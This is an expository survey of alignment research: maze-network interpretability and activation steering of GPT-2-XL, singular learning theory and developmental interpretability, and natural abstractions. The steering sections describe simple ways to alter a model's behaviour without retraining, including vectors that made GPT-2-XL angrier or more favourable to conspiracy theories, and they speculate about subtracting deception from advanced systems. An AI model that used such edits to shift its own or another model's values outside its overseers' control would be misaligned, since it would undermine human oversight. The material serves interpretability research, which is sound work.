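Team members wrote down predictions with probabilities throughout the project. Before publishing any results, they posted a questionnaire so that readers could do the same. One question was whether the network had a single goal, several goals that were active in different contexts, or something stranger.

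In the new mazes the mouse sometimes went to the cheese, and sometimes passed within three squares of it on the way to the top right corner. In a few mazes it did neither and stopped at a dead end well below the corner. The team had expected the network to have two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and at first dismissed these cases as exceptions. It later called the dismissal a mistake and concluded that the network's goals were richer than those two.

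### When the mouse chose the cheese

To find out what the choice depended on, Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes with a "decision square", where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. They left out mazes with cheese in the original training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the runs, so a person who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression, fitted to a weighted sum of three distances, was right 82.4 percent of the time. The mouse was more likely to take the cheese if the cheese was

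- closer to the top-right square in a straight line,
- fewer steps from the decision square along the maze's paths, or
- closer to the decision square in a straight line, even through walls.

Turner had proposed testing the last of these before the project began. An agent that only wanted its reward as soon as possible would care about the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance. Shard theory suggested that cheese nearby in the picture would activate the cheese shard more strongly, even if the path to it was long.

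The effect was in the predicted direction but small. Leaving out the straight-line distance to the cheese lowered the regression's accuracy from 82.4 to 81.7 percent, while leaving out the distance between the cheese and the corner lowered it to 75.9 percent. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on thirteen of Langosco's networks, including the one they had studied, with about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for the other two distances had the expected sign in all thirteen networks. The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese had the expected sign in nine, was zero in three, and had the opposite sign in one.

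One reader pointed out that the distances were strongly correlated with one another, which can make a regression's coefficients misleading. The team repeated the regression on 200 random subsets of the features, and the sign of this coefficient never changed. In a second set of 10,000 mazes, however, the straight-line distance did not improve some of the regressions. The network's design could also explain the effect without shard theory. Its layers pass information between neighbouring parts of the picture, so cheese that is far away in the picture may have less influence on what the network computes near the mouse.

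### Eleven channels and one edited number

The team next looked at the activations about halfway through the network, which form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They found eleven such channels by eye.

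If these channels carry only the cheese's location, replacing their activations with those from another maze that has the cheese in the same place should make no difference. Mini and colleagues tried this on 200 mazes and recorded whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. The action changed in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40 percent when it was somewhere else. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's location, and some other information.

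The result was less impressive when averaged over every square of 30 mazes. Swapping the eleven channels changed the action probabilities by 0.88 percent when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26 percent when it was elsewhere. Swapping eleven randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.60 and 0.54 percent. Turner had expected a clearer difference. The team suspected that it had picked channels with unusually large effects on behaviour, and that averaging hid a few important changes among many trivial ones.

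Turner proposed the next experiment. Channel 55 normally has a value of about 0.6 at the cheese. The team set a single activation in it to 5.5, at a point corresponding to another part of the maze, and let the network finish its computation. The mouse often headed for that point and ignored the real cheese. Targets near the usual route to the top-right corner worked best. When asked about harder cases, Turner guessed that editing about eleven activations would send the mouse to the top left 50 percent of the time and to the bottom right about 14 percent of the time, but he hadn't measured either.

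The later paper measured how directly the mouse would go to each square. For a path of n steps, it multiplied the probabilities of the n correct actions and took the nth root, which gives a typical probability per step. Averaged over all the squares of 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. If every step had these probabilities, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without deviating 1.3 percent of the time with the first edit and 2.6 percent with the second, though it could reach the square more often by wandering. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the team had not found.

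A reader asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only hold the network's belief about where the cheese was. Turner replied that any motivation must be made of simpler parts that don't look like motivations individually. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a target whose location normally depends on where the cheese is. Another team member added that different cheese channels seemed to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

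The reader accepted that motivations reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent, because there is no dependable way to predict which complicated plan the agent would then make. Turner agreed, and was more interested in how training builds motivations than in redirecting an advanced AI this way. This limit matters for alignment because misleading a network about the location of cheese does not show that a similar method could make a system stop wanting something.

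### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Turner had tried a simpler edit before anyone noticed channel 55. He ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without, with the mouse on its starting square in both. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives the "cheese vector":

V = A(maze with cheese) − A(same maze without cheese)

A stands for the 32,768 activations halfway through the network. At each step as the mouse moved through the maze, the researchers replaced A with A + αV, where V is the cheese vector and the coefficient α sets the strength and direction of the edit. With α = −1, they subtracted the cheese vector.

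On the starting square, subtracting the vector has exactly the same effect as removing the cheese, because it leaves the activations for the maze without cheese. The activations are different on every other square, so the same vector was not guaranteed to work there. Yet over 100 mazes, the median probability of taking the path to the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the effect did not come from general disruption.

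The team first thought the vector represented a general desire for cheese. Adding it, with α = +1, should then have made the mouse seek cheese more often, but it had almost no effect. A vector from one maze also usually failed in another. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hid the cheese at one place in the picture, and that adding it signalled cheese that the network already detected. This explained why the vector worked in a different maze as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector and removing the cheese produced almost identical behaviour in several mazes but not in a few others, so the explanation is incomplete. It still suggests that the team's most dramatic result came mainly from changing what the network perceived.

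A colleague then told Turner that if the method was as general as he hoped, he should be able to find a second vector in the maze network. Turner had already tried and failed to find one in January. Grietzer had since noticed that the top right attracted the mouse more strongly when the mouse could get closer to the picture's actual corner. In a follow-up at the end of March, Turner opened a path to that corner in a copy of a maze, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the copy's. Adding this "top-right vector" drew the mouse to the corner, including in a maze where it had previously stopped short.

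Unlike the cheese vector, the top-right vector often worked in mazes with quite different layouts, which makes it a better candidate for something like a goal. But vectors from small mazes could lead the mouse to the middle of a large one, and a coefficient of 20 ruined the mouse's behaviour. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why. When he added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, he got both effects.

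Based on the maze results, the team proposed the "algebraic value-editing conjecture", which holds that such simple subtractions can deeply change a model's alignment-relevant properties without retraining it. For example, a researcher might compute a "niceness vector" from prompts that lead to nice and unkind replies, and add it. The team thought it unlikely but possible that someone could "subtract out the deception" from an advanced system.

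Few of the predictions that the team reported on were specific enough to count strongly for or against shard theory:

| Expectation | Probability given beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance to the cheese matters, apart from the number of steps | None published | Yes in the main network, but the effect was small and varied across networks |
| The farther the decision square is from the training corner, the less often the mouse takes the cheese | None published | The first regression gave the opposite sign, probably a statistical artefact |
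| The first attempt at a top-right vector works | 30% | It worked |
| The cheese vector visibly works in at least 7 of the 14 other networks | 80% | It worked in 13, one of them doubtful; the last network never went out of its way for cheese |
| Simple vector edits can quickly change a language model's values | 60%, then 35%, then 65% | Turner later counted this as a success |

Turner forgot to record a prediction before he edited channel 55, so the most striking retargeting result cannot count as a successful forecast. His forecasts about whether his technique would work were well calibrated or too cautious. Those successes support the technique, but someone with no view about how reward forms values could have made the same forecasts.

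### The same subtraction in GPT-2-XL

In May 2023 Turner and his colleagues applied the method to GPT-2-XL, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2-XL splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has a list of 1,600 activations, called the residual stream, and each layer of the network takes the list as input and adds to it.

The team's worked example uses the prompt "I love dogs", which has four positions: a marker that opens the text, then "I", "love" and "dogs". To keep the arithmetic simple, it pretends that each position has one activation instead of 1,600. The researchers first run the model on a different prompt, "wedding", which has two positions, the marker and the word. Just before layer 6 the activations there are −10 and 36. They save these two numbers, which are the steering vector. They then run the model on "I love dogs" and pause just before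 layer 6. If the activations at that point are a, b, c and d, they change them to

a − 10, b + 36, c, d

and let the model finish as usual. The model's later layers now process the sentence with some of the activations for "wedding" mixed in, which changes the probabilities of the words that follow. To double the strength, the researchers would add −20 and 72 instead.

They found that the model stayed more coherent if they used two contrasting prompts. The general formula is

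h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

where h is the model's activations on the user's text just before the chosen layer, h₊ and h₋ are its activations there on the two contrasting prompts, and c is the strength. The opening marker gives the same activations in both prompts, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the subtraction cancels them. What remains is the difference between the prompts' words. Nobody has to train anything or collect examples of the desired behaviour, although someone does have to choose the prompts, the layer and the strength.

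When the "Love" minus "Hate" vector was added at layer 6 with a strength of 5, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you're a wonderful person". Without steering, it wrote "you're a coward". Other vectors made its text angrier, more focused on weddings, or more favorable to conspiracy theories. The team usually spent a few minutes finding each vector. They published the best of three sets of results, so typical results were somewhat less impressive.

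Some vectors worked imprecisely. The team made one by subtracting the activations for a sentence placing the Eiffel Tower in France from those for a sentence placing it in Rome. In the three steered continuations the team published, people flocked to see the tower at the Vatican, in Florence, and in the French Quarter of New Orleans. A vector meant to stop the model from talking about people getting hurt produced a story in which a rock hurtled towards a child and "was never talked about". The team also spent an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French but didn't find one.

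The last two examples suggested that the method might only insert extra words for the model to copy. The researchers had some evidence against this. Their Eiffel Tower vector made the model capitalize the name, although the prompt had it in lower case. GPT-2 treats the two spellings as different tokens, so the model wasn't just repeating the prompt. But a vector made from a sentence on talking about weddings led the model to write "talk about weddings", even when the team added it as late as layer 20.

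The team also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a text. Adding a wedding vector lowered GPT-2-XL's perplexity on sentences about weddings without raising it on unrelated sentences. This was better evidence than a few selected continuations, since it showed that the vector could change the model's predictions about one topic and leave others intact. But a change of topic is very different from the niceness or honesty in Turner's conjecture, and later research on steering had to test how far the method extended.

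### Credit for the theory

Turner believed the maze experiments had found shards. In discussing the March results, he listed several claims he thought they supported. The network had several goals, and the context determined which was active. Its training history helped predict when each would be active, since cheese had more influence near the corner where the mouse used to find it. The goals also had smaller parts that the team could edit separately, as the different effects of channels 42 and 55 showed.

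The regressions give some support to the claim about context, but Mini and colleagues presented them as evidence against only one alternative, that the network chooses between its goals at random. A single circuit would also respond to distances, and nobody would need to divide it into a cheese shard and a corner shard to predict its choices. The channel edits are better evidence of separate parts, since changing a few activations redirected the mouse without destroying its ability to solve mazes. However, most of the eleven channels seem to carry the location of the cheese, which almost any successful maze-solver would have to represent.

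Turner's best argument was against the idea that training selects whichever goals earn the most reward. In the network's training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in a 25-square region, so stopping at the corner would often have earned nothing. He argued that if reward came first and the network's other tendencies only broke ties, training should have produced a mouse that always went to the cheese. The mouse's attraction to the corner counts against that view. But when he put this argument to other researchers, one asked whether anybody held that view. If reward were all that mattered, training would have produced a network that had simply memorised its mazes, and nobody predicted that.

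Another reader predicted that an agent trained with the cheese placed differently would reach it in well over 69 percent of the new mazes, the rate in the team's first analysis. The reader also asked where shard theory predicted that agent would end up when it failed, such as the top right or the bottom right. A higher rate would not refute shard theory, which also predicts that a change in training will change an agent's values. Predicting the failures in advance would test the theory better. The mouse's competing goals may also reflect the limits of a small network more than how reward forms values. The team could show that its network had finished learning, since its reward in training had levelled off at the maximum. The experiments on Langosco's other networks varied where the cheese appeared in training but kept the network's size and design the same, so they could not show whether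 a more capable agent would behave differently.

Steering worked on GPT-2-XL, but the experiments could not test shard theory's main claim, that past reinforcement creates values, because OpenAI had trained the model to predict text, without rewards. Turner's essays had suggested that a loss shapes a network's computations in much the same way as reward, but the experiments did not test that either.

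Researchers had also steered neural networks before shard theory existed. They had added "smile vectors" to image generators to change the expression on a face, and long before that they had done arithmetic on the lists of numbers that represent words. Nishant Subramani and colleagues published steering vectors for language models in May 2022, two months before the first shard theory essay. They found their vectors by optimisation, which means repeatedly adjusting the numbers. Turner's team used a faster method that only required running the model on two prompts. At about the same time as Turner, Kenneth Li and colleagues made language models more truthful by editing activations, without using shard theory.

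Turner said that earlier work on a "truth vector" inspired the cheese vector. His team also described the two mazes behind the top-right vector as a "contrast pair", after Collin Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search. One immediate source of the steering method was therefore the experimental work on eliciting latent knowledge.

Turner said he would not have tried the maze project without shard theory, and that it helped him decide what to look for. He also said he had not yet worked out carefully how much credit it deserved. His team was more dismissive of theory when describing its working habits: "Who cares about a lit review or some fancy theory". The team's method was easy for other people to pick up. Mini and Grietzer had joined as trainees and made several of the central contributions to the maze study, and the team released notebooks in which anyone could type two prompts,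 choose a layer and a strength, and see what GPT-2 wrote.

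## From singular learning theory to developmental interpretability, 2022–2024

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that draws on algebraic geometry, already had its main theorems when it reached alignment research. Watanabe had set out the theory in a 2009 book, but it was still little used in deep learning when Murfet, Wei and colleagues invited researchers to apply it there in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020). Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, brought the theory to alignment, and an experimental programme called developmental interpretability grew up around it. The programme studies how a network's internal structure forms during training in order to understand that structure. Watanabe's theorems describe an idealised kind of learning, so researchers first had to find out whether they apply to networks trained in practice.

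### Why neural networks are singular

A statistical model is regular if every setting of its parameters gives different predictions and any small change to the parameters changes the predictions at a nonzero rate. A straight-line model is regular, since changing the slope or intercept always changes the line. A model that fails either condition is singular.

Neural networks meet neither condition. Many of them use neurons that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. If all the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming weights can take any value without affecting behaviour. The rescaling works at almost all settings of the weights, but the incoming weights are free only where the outgoing weights are zero, so some solutions have many more equivalent neighbours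 than others.

Classical statistics treats the loss near the best parameters as a bowl and measures how steeply the sides curve. Around a network's best weights, the loss doesn't change in some directions, so its curvature in those directions is zero and the classical formulas divide by zero. Watanabe's singular learning theory instead measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" rises.

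If a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w², the weights with a loss of at most ε lie between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). The exponent of ε, 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second, is the learning coefficient, λ. Dividing ε by 16 divides the length of the first interval by 4 but the length of the second by only 2. A lower coefficient means that more nearby weights have a loss close to the minimum.

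With many weights, the interval becomes a volume, which shrinks roughly as ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. Watanabe's coefficient, λ, describes a whole model. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of one setting of the weights, giving the local learning coefficient, or LLC. They explain it as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the permitted error halves. The coefficient is d/2 everywhere in a regular model with d parameters, but in a singular model it can be far lower and differs between solutions.

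### How more data changes the preferred solution

The theorems concern Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every possible setting of the weights and multiplies each one by the probability that setting gives the data. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior. The learner updates the probabilities of all the settings at once and doesn't move from one setting to another.

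To compare regions of weights, Watanabe used the free energy, which is low when a region has a large share of the posterior:

F = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

Here n is the number of data points, L(w) is the average loss on them, φ(w) is the prior, and the integral runs over the region. He proved that for large n, under certain technical conditions,

F ≈ nL(w\*) + λ log n

where w\* is the best setting in the region, λ is its coefficient, and log is the natural logarithm. The first term penalises a bad fit and the second penalises complexity. Because n grows much faster than log n, complexity matters most when data are scarce.

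Suppose solution B's loss is 0.001 lower than solution A's, but its coefficient is 10 higher. The posterior favours B once 0.001n exceeds 10 log n, at about 117,000 data points. With 100,000 points, B gains 100 from its better fit and loses 115 through its complexity, so the posterior favours A by a factor of e^15, or more than three million to one. With 130,000 points, B gains 130 and loses 118, so the odds favour B by about 200,000 to one. This shift from near certainty about A to near certainty about B, after a 30 percent increase in data, is a Bayesian phase transition. The formula's smaller terms, omitted here, could shift the threshold.

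The theory therefore predicts that as data accumulate, the posterior will jump between solutions, usually towards lower loss and higher complexity. *Patterning* (2026) still starts from this principle, called internal model selection. But nobody could test this prediction on a network without knowing the network's coefficients.

### Estimating the coefficient

Calculating a learning coefficient exactly takes difficult algebraic geometry, and mathematicians have managed it for only a few types of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formula for an upper bound, which shows how far exact theory still is from large language models. Experiments became possible because Lau and colleagues found a way to estimate the LLC from samples:

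estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average loss near w\* − loss at w\*)

The averaging has to follow a particular probability distribution, in which nearby weights with low loss are more likely. To sample from it, the researchers use a procedure that resembles ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start at the trained weights, w\*.
2. Calculate the slope of the loss on a small random batch of data and move the weights slightly downhill.
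3. Pull the weights a little way back towards w\*, and add random noise.
4. Repeat thousands of times, discard the early steps, and average the loss over the rest.

If the loss around w\* has many flat directions, the noise moves the weights without raising the loss much, and the estimate is low. The one-weight examples show why the formula works. If we write c for n / log n and ignore the pull towards w\*, then for the loss w² the sampler visits each w with probability proportional to exp(−cw²). The average loss is then 1/(2c), and multiplying by c gives 1/2. For the loss w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4c), which gives 1/4.

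Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. A single layer could compute the same function, but the loss around the weights of a deep linear network has a complicated shape. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had worked out the exact coefficients for these networks. Across more than 500 randomly built networks with up to 100 million weights, the estimates were close to the theoretical values. They stayed accurate when the researchers started from weights found by training instead of the known best weights.

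In one of several smaller checks, the estimates for a small nonlinear network agreed with those from a slower, more exact sampler for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points. In another, rescaling a network's layers without changing its behaviour didn't change the estimate, even across eight orders of magnitude, although the researchers had to adjust the sampler by hand. A network with 1.9 million weights, trained to recognise handwritten digits, had an LLC of around 1,000, compared with about 930,000 for a regular model of that size.

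Nobody knows the true local learning coefficient (LLC) for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so the researchers could only compare estimates. They changed the training settings one at a time. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all lowered the estimated LLC and raised accuracy on new images. The training loss had fallen to zero in most of these runs, so it could not have distinguished them.

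The estimator needs careful tuning. If the sampler's steps are too small, it doesn't explore enough and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the estimate is too high or the calculation breaks down. The sampler may also move to a point with lower loss than the starting point, which can make the estimate negative even though the true LLC is never negative. Lau and colleagues removed such failures from the ResNet18 results by hand, and based most of their tuning advice on deep linear networks because those had known answers. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that the pull towards w\* does not change the coefficient being estimated. A proved theorem gives the LLC its meaning, but the evidence that the estimator measures it in ordinary networks is partly empirical.

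*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead estimates the volume of good weights directly. This method can compare unrelated networks, doesn't require the weights to be at a minimum of the loss, and needs few samples.

### Polygons in a toy network

Timaeus, a research organisation that announced itself in October 2023 to pursue this work with Murfet's group, had two main doubts at its founding. The first was whether anyone could estimate the theory's quantities at a sufficient scale, and whether its predictions would hold for realistic models, especially language models. The second was how common phase transitions were in training, and whether researchers could detect them. Timaeus called the second doubt the strongest criticism it knew of, because even common transitions might not be a useful target for alignment.

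The most direct test used a tiny network that Nelson Elhage and colleagues had designed in 2022 to study how networks store more features than they have dimensions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studied a version that compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct the six. In each example, only one of the six is nonzero. The network's weights assign each input an arrow in a plane, and training tends to arrange the arrows as regular polygons. A hexagon represents all six inputs, while a pentagon represents five and leaves out the sixth.

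This network is simple enough that Chen and colleagues could derive the losses and coefficients on paper:

| Arrangement | Learning coefficient | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, with a constant guess for the ignored input | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon's coefficient is 1.5 higher than the plain pentagon's because it fixes three numbers that the pentagon leaves free, each adding one half: the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and an associated constant. The free-energy formula predicts that the pentagon will dominate the posterior when there are few data points and the hexagon when there are many. The pentagon with a guess is as complex as the hexagon and fits worse, so it should have less posterior weight than the hexagon at any dataset size where the formula's main terms determine the result.

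Chen and colleagues sampled from the Bayesian posterior at different values of n and found the main transition that the theory predicted. This was a real test of the theory because the coefficients were derived algebraically and might not have matched the samples.

They then trained the same network in the usual way, by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The loss alternated between plateaus and sudden drops, and the estimated LLC jumped up with each drop, a pattern they called "opposing staircases". They proposed that behind each such jump in training there is a Bayesian phase transition between the same two kinds of solution, and named this the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis". The evidence for it was weaker than for the Bayesian prediction itself. In the theorems the amount of data increases, whereas in SGD the number of training steps does, and no theorem shows that one can stand in for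 the other.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for similar changes in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One of their networks was a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and solved made-up regression problems. For each problem, it received several pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and had to predict the output for a new input. The rule changed from problem to problem, so the network had to infer it from the examples, which is called in-context learning.

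They saved copies of both networks throughout training and estimated the LLC of each copy. After smoothing the resulting curve, they looked for plateaus, where the LLC briefly stopped rising or falling, and treated these as boundaries between stages. They set these boundaries before checking whether the networks' behaviour or internal structure had changed in each stage.

The plateaus divided the language model's training into five stages. In stage one, it learned which word or part of a word tends to follow the current one. In stage two, it began using word positions and learned common short phrases. The next two stages produced a mechanism that Catherine Olsson and colleagues had described in 2022, which uses attention heads, components that pass information between positions in a text. "Previous-token" heads, which give each position information about what came just before it, formed in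 stage three. "Induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again, formed in stage four. The model's in-context learning improved as these heads formed.

The regression network first learned the single answer that works best without using the examples. It then learned to use the examples, and later specialised in the kinds of problem that were common in its training data.

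The match with induction heads is encouraging because other researchers had discovered them without using the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues also found similar stage divisions when they repeated the training from different random starting points. In the regression network, standard measures of the loss's curvature didn't show the same clear boundaries. But the researchers chose which changes to measure separately for each network, and a search for notable changes in a long training run will probably find some in any given interval. Hoogland and colleagues called their results preliminary evidence. They also applied the estimator to weights from the middle of training, although the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss. Their estimates were stable when they used a strong enough pull towards those weights.

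The LLC fell during some of the stages, which complicates the comparison with the toy network. If a later solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, the main terms of the free-energy formula favour it however few data points there are. A Bayesian learner would have had no reason to prefer the earlier solution, so SGD may have just found it first. Hoogland and colleagues noted that the formula's smaller terms may also affect which solution is favoured.

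About four months after its launch, Timaeus wrote that these results had significantly reduced both doubts. It was confident about estimation in deep linear networks and thought there was a good chance of extending it to much larger nonlinear ones, though the largest language model it cited had 3 million weights; estimates for models with billions came later. It did not expect all of a network's structure to form in distinct stages, but thought enough important structure would. It also said that the basic science would be justified only if it contributed to alignment. The results so far concerned how networks learn and did not address any dangerous behaviour.

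The work was already easier to share than Watanabe's mathematics. Timaeus released a software package with introductory notebooks and a list of open problems, so newcomers could estimate an LLC without knowing how to resolve a singularity. The work most lacked senior researchers who could choose directions and lead projects.

### Attention heads that grow apart

A local learning coefficient for a whole network can show that something has changed, but not where. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) adapted the measurement to single attention heads by letting the sampler change only the weights of the head being measured. It also calculated the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code, to find out what the head is useful for.

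They applied this to the same two-layer language models. The heads' curves were similar early in training, then separated into distinctive patterns for different types of head. The curves alone were enough to sort the heads automatically into types, including induction heads, previous-token heads and heads that had memorised common word sequences. Heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher coefficients. Jesse Hoogland, Timaeus's executive director, described these results in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*.

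When the researchers switched to code data, the induction heads' coefficients rose, and two heads that had seemed to do the same job now differed. Further analysis showed that one of them specialised in punctuation and other syntax.

The measurements also helped the team find a mechanism it had not known about. During training, the coefficient for memorised sequences began to fall in the first layer while it was still rising in the second, which suggested that information was moving from one layer to the other. By disabling particular heads and the connections between them, the researchers found pairs of heads in different layers that worked together to match nested brackets and quotation marks. They called this mechanism the "multigram circuit". The discovery is better evidence that the refined LLC is useful than the match with induction heads, because the researchers weren't already looking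 for the circuit. But the LLC only supplied a clue, which they confirmed with established methods. Hoogland told Filan that several other techniques could probably have sorted the heads too, and that his team still didn't fully understand the model.

### Whether a low coefficient means a simple function

In November 2023 Joar Skalse's *My criticism of singular learning theory* criticised the claim that had drawn many people to the theory. Neural networks often have enough weights to memorise their training data and fail on everything else, yet they usually do well on new data. Several popular introductions suggested that the theory explained this, because Bayesian learning favours solutions with low coefficients and those solutions are simple.

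Skalse replied that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function. He described a model that fits polynomials, in which the constant term is a product of five parameters, the coefficient of x is a product of four, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a single parameter. Given one data point, at x = 1 and y = 1, the natural guess is that y is always 1. Skalse argued that the theory favours y = x⁴ instead, because so many other parameters can then vary without changing the function.

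One reader disputed his calculation, but Murfet granted that somebody could build a model with the property Skalse wanted. Lau and colleagues later published a cleaner example, with a single weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸ × (a simple function) + (1 − w⁸) × (a random lookup table)

The simple function corresponds to w = 1 and has a coefficient of 1/2. The lookup table corresponds to w = 0, where changing w slightly has almost no effect, and has a coefficient of 1/16. This model is biased towards the lookup table because its coefficient is lower. Lau and colleagues accepted that the LLC measures how hard a function is for a particular model to represent, and that a bias towards low LLC could not by itself explain why networks learn simple functions.

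The mathematician Patrick Forré defended the theory by pointing out that the coefficient already depends on how a model turns parameters into functions, which Skalse had said the theory ignored. The theory also gives the expected error of Bayesian learners on new data, which is roughly λ/n for n data points. Another defender thought the polynomial example unrepresentative because it has the same symmetries everywhere, whereas in neural networks simpler functions tend to leave the parameters extra freedom to vary. Skalse agreed that low coefficients probably go with simplicity in neural networks, but objected that the theorems don't show it.

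Murfet conceded most of this. In his view, the theory came close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can do well on new data at all, but didn't explain why neural networks in particular do. He said he had met people who wrongly believed it explained the latter, and that Skalse's criticism of how its supporters had presented it was fair. He now valued it for understanding phase transitions and the structures that emerge in training, where Skalse also expected it to help. The criticism thus narrowed the claims made for the theory but had little effect on the developmental experiments.

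Skalse also objected that the theorems assume unlimited data and a very smooth loss, and that many networks don't have such a loss. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises the same concern about data, arguing that in networks with very many weights, the error in Watanabe's formula at realistic amounts of data could be enormous, perhaps exponential in the number of weights. Murfet thought only experiments could settle whether the formula was accurate enough. The formula had worked surprisingly well with relatively few data points in the toy network, but he considered the question open for large language models.

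### Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning

A Bayesian learner considers every possible setting of the weights, while SGD follows one path and has information only about the loss nearby. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes Bayesian learning as the best-understood method for singular models, and the theory's guarantees apply to that method. Skalse did not think this difference was serious, because he believed experiments showed that gradient descent behaves much like random sampling from the posterior. Murfet thought it mattered more. Another participant in their discussion gave the example of networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock), which sometimes memorise their training examples even though a general solution exists. He argued that nobody could explain this without distinguishing SGD from Bayesian sampling.

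Local search can also fail to find some solutions. Suppose a network has to learn whether a hidden group of its inputs contains an odd number of ones. Knowing part of the group doesn't help, since the remaining inputs can always flip the answer. Until the network has identified nearly the whole group, the loss provides no information about which direction to move in. Training can therefore do little better than random search, and the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the group. A Bayesian learner doesn't have this difficulty, because the right weights are already among those it considers.

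Many solutions are easier to reach because their parts are useful separately. If a solution needs 120 effective parameters, but training can first find two useful parts of 50 each and then a connection of 30, the time to reach it should depend mainly on the parts of 50. This estimate is a conjecture. The chance of SGD reaching a solution also depends on the routes that lead there, which the LLC leaves out because it describes only the solution's surroundings.

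This objection doesn't refute the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that each sudden change in training corresponds to a Bayesian transition, but allows for Bayesian transitions that SGD never makes. Developers therefore can't use the hypothesis to predict which structures a network will learn. Hoogland told Filan in late 2024 that much of the work still consisted of testing how far the Bayesian predictions carried over to SGD.

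### What counts as a phase transition

Machine learning researchers often call any sudden fall in the loss a phase transition. Critics of developmental interpretability pointed out that an S-shaped curve has other explanations. For instance, if two parts of a network are useful only together, each improves slowly until the other is partly formed, and then both improve quickly. This produces a curve that looks like a phase transition but can be explained without free energy.

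Chen and colleagues distinguished Bayesian phase transitions from dynamical transitions, which are rapid changes during training in which the network moves from one kind of solution to another. Researchers who observe a dynamical transition can look for evidence of an underlying Bayesian one. With enough data, a Bayesian transition mainly requires the later solution to have a lower loss and a higher local learning coefficient (LLC), and researchers can estimate both.

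After the transformer experiments, Timaeus began calling the changes it had found "developmental stages", a term borrowed from biology, because they weren't always fast when measured in training steps. It still described them as consistent with Bayesian phase transitions, but those transitions require the LLC to rise, and in some of the stages it fell.

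## Natural latents and the search for them in trained networks, 2021–2026

The natural latents agenda started from John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that some ways of summarising the world are so useful that almost any capable mind will adopt them. In 2021, Wentworth began a project to test the hypothesis.

An abstraction, in this sense, is a short summary that keeps the information needed for prediction and drops the rest. The main example in *The Plan − 2025 Update* is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so an observer whose measurements are even slightly imprecise soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules. The collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. After a short time, these are the only quantities that a person or a superintelligent AI would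 be able to use to predict the gas.

The hypothesis claims that the physical world has such summaries, that people's concepts largely match them, and that other minds, including AI systems, will converge on them too. Wentworth accepts that a system could in principle simulate every particle instead, but it would need vastly more computation or data, so he expects nearly all highly capable systems to use the natural abstractions.

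If Wentworth is right, eliciting latent knowledge becomes easier, because shared abstractions would let people translate an AI's concepts into human ones. He plans to understand abstraction well enough to find a good alignment target among an AI's own concepts, and then to redirect the AI's problem-solving towards it.

### When two minds can translate

Two models can make identical predictions but work in completely different ways inside, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, so agreement about predictions is not enough for one mind to translate another's concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove what else is needed.

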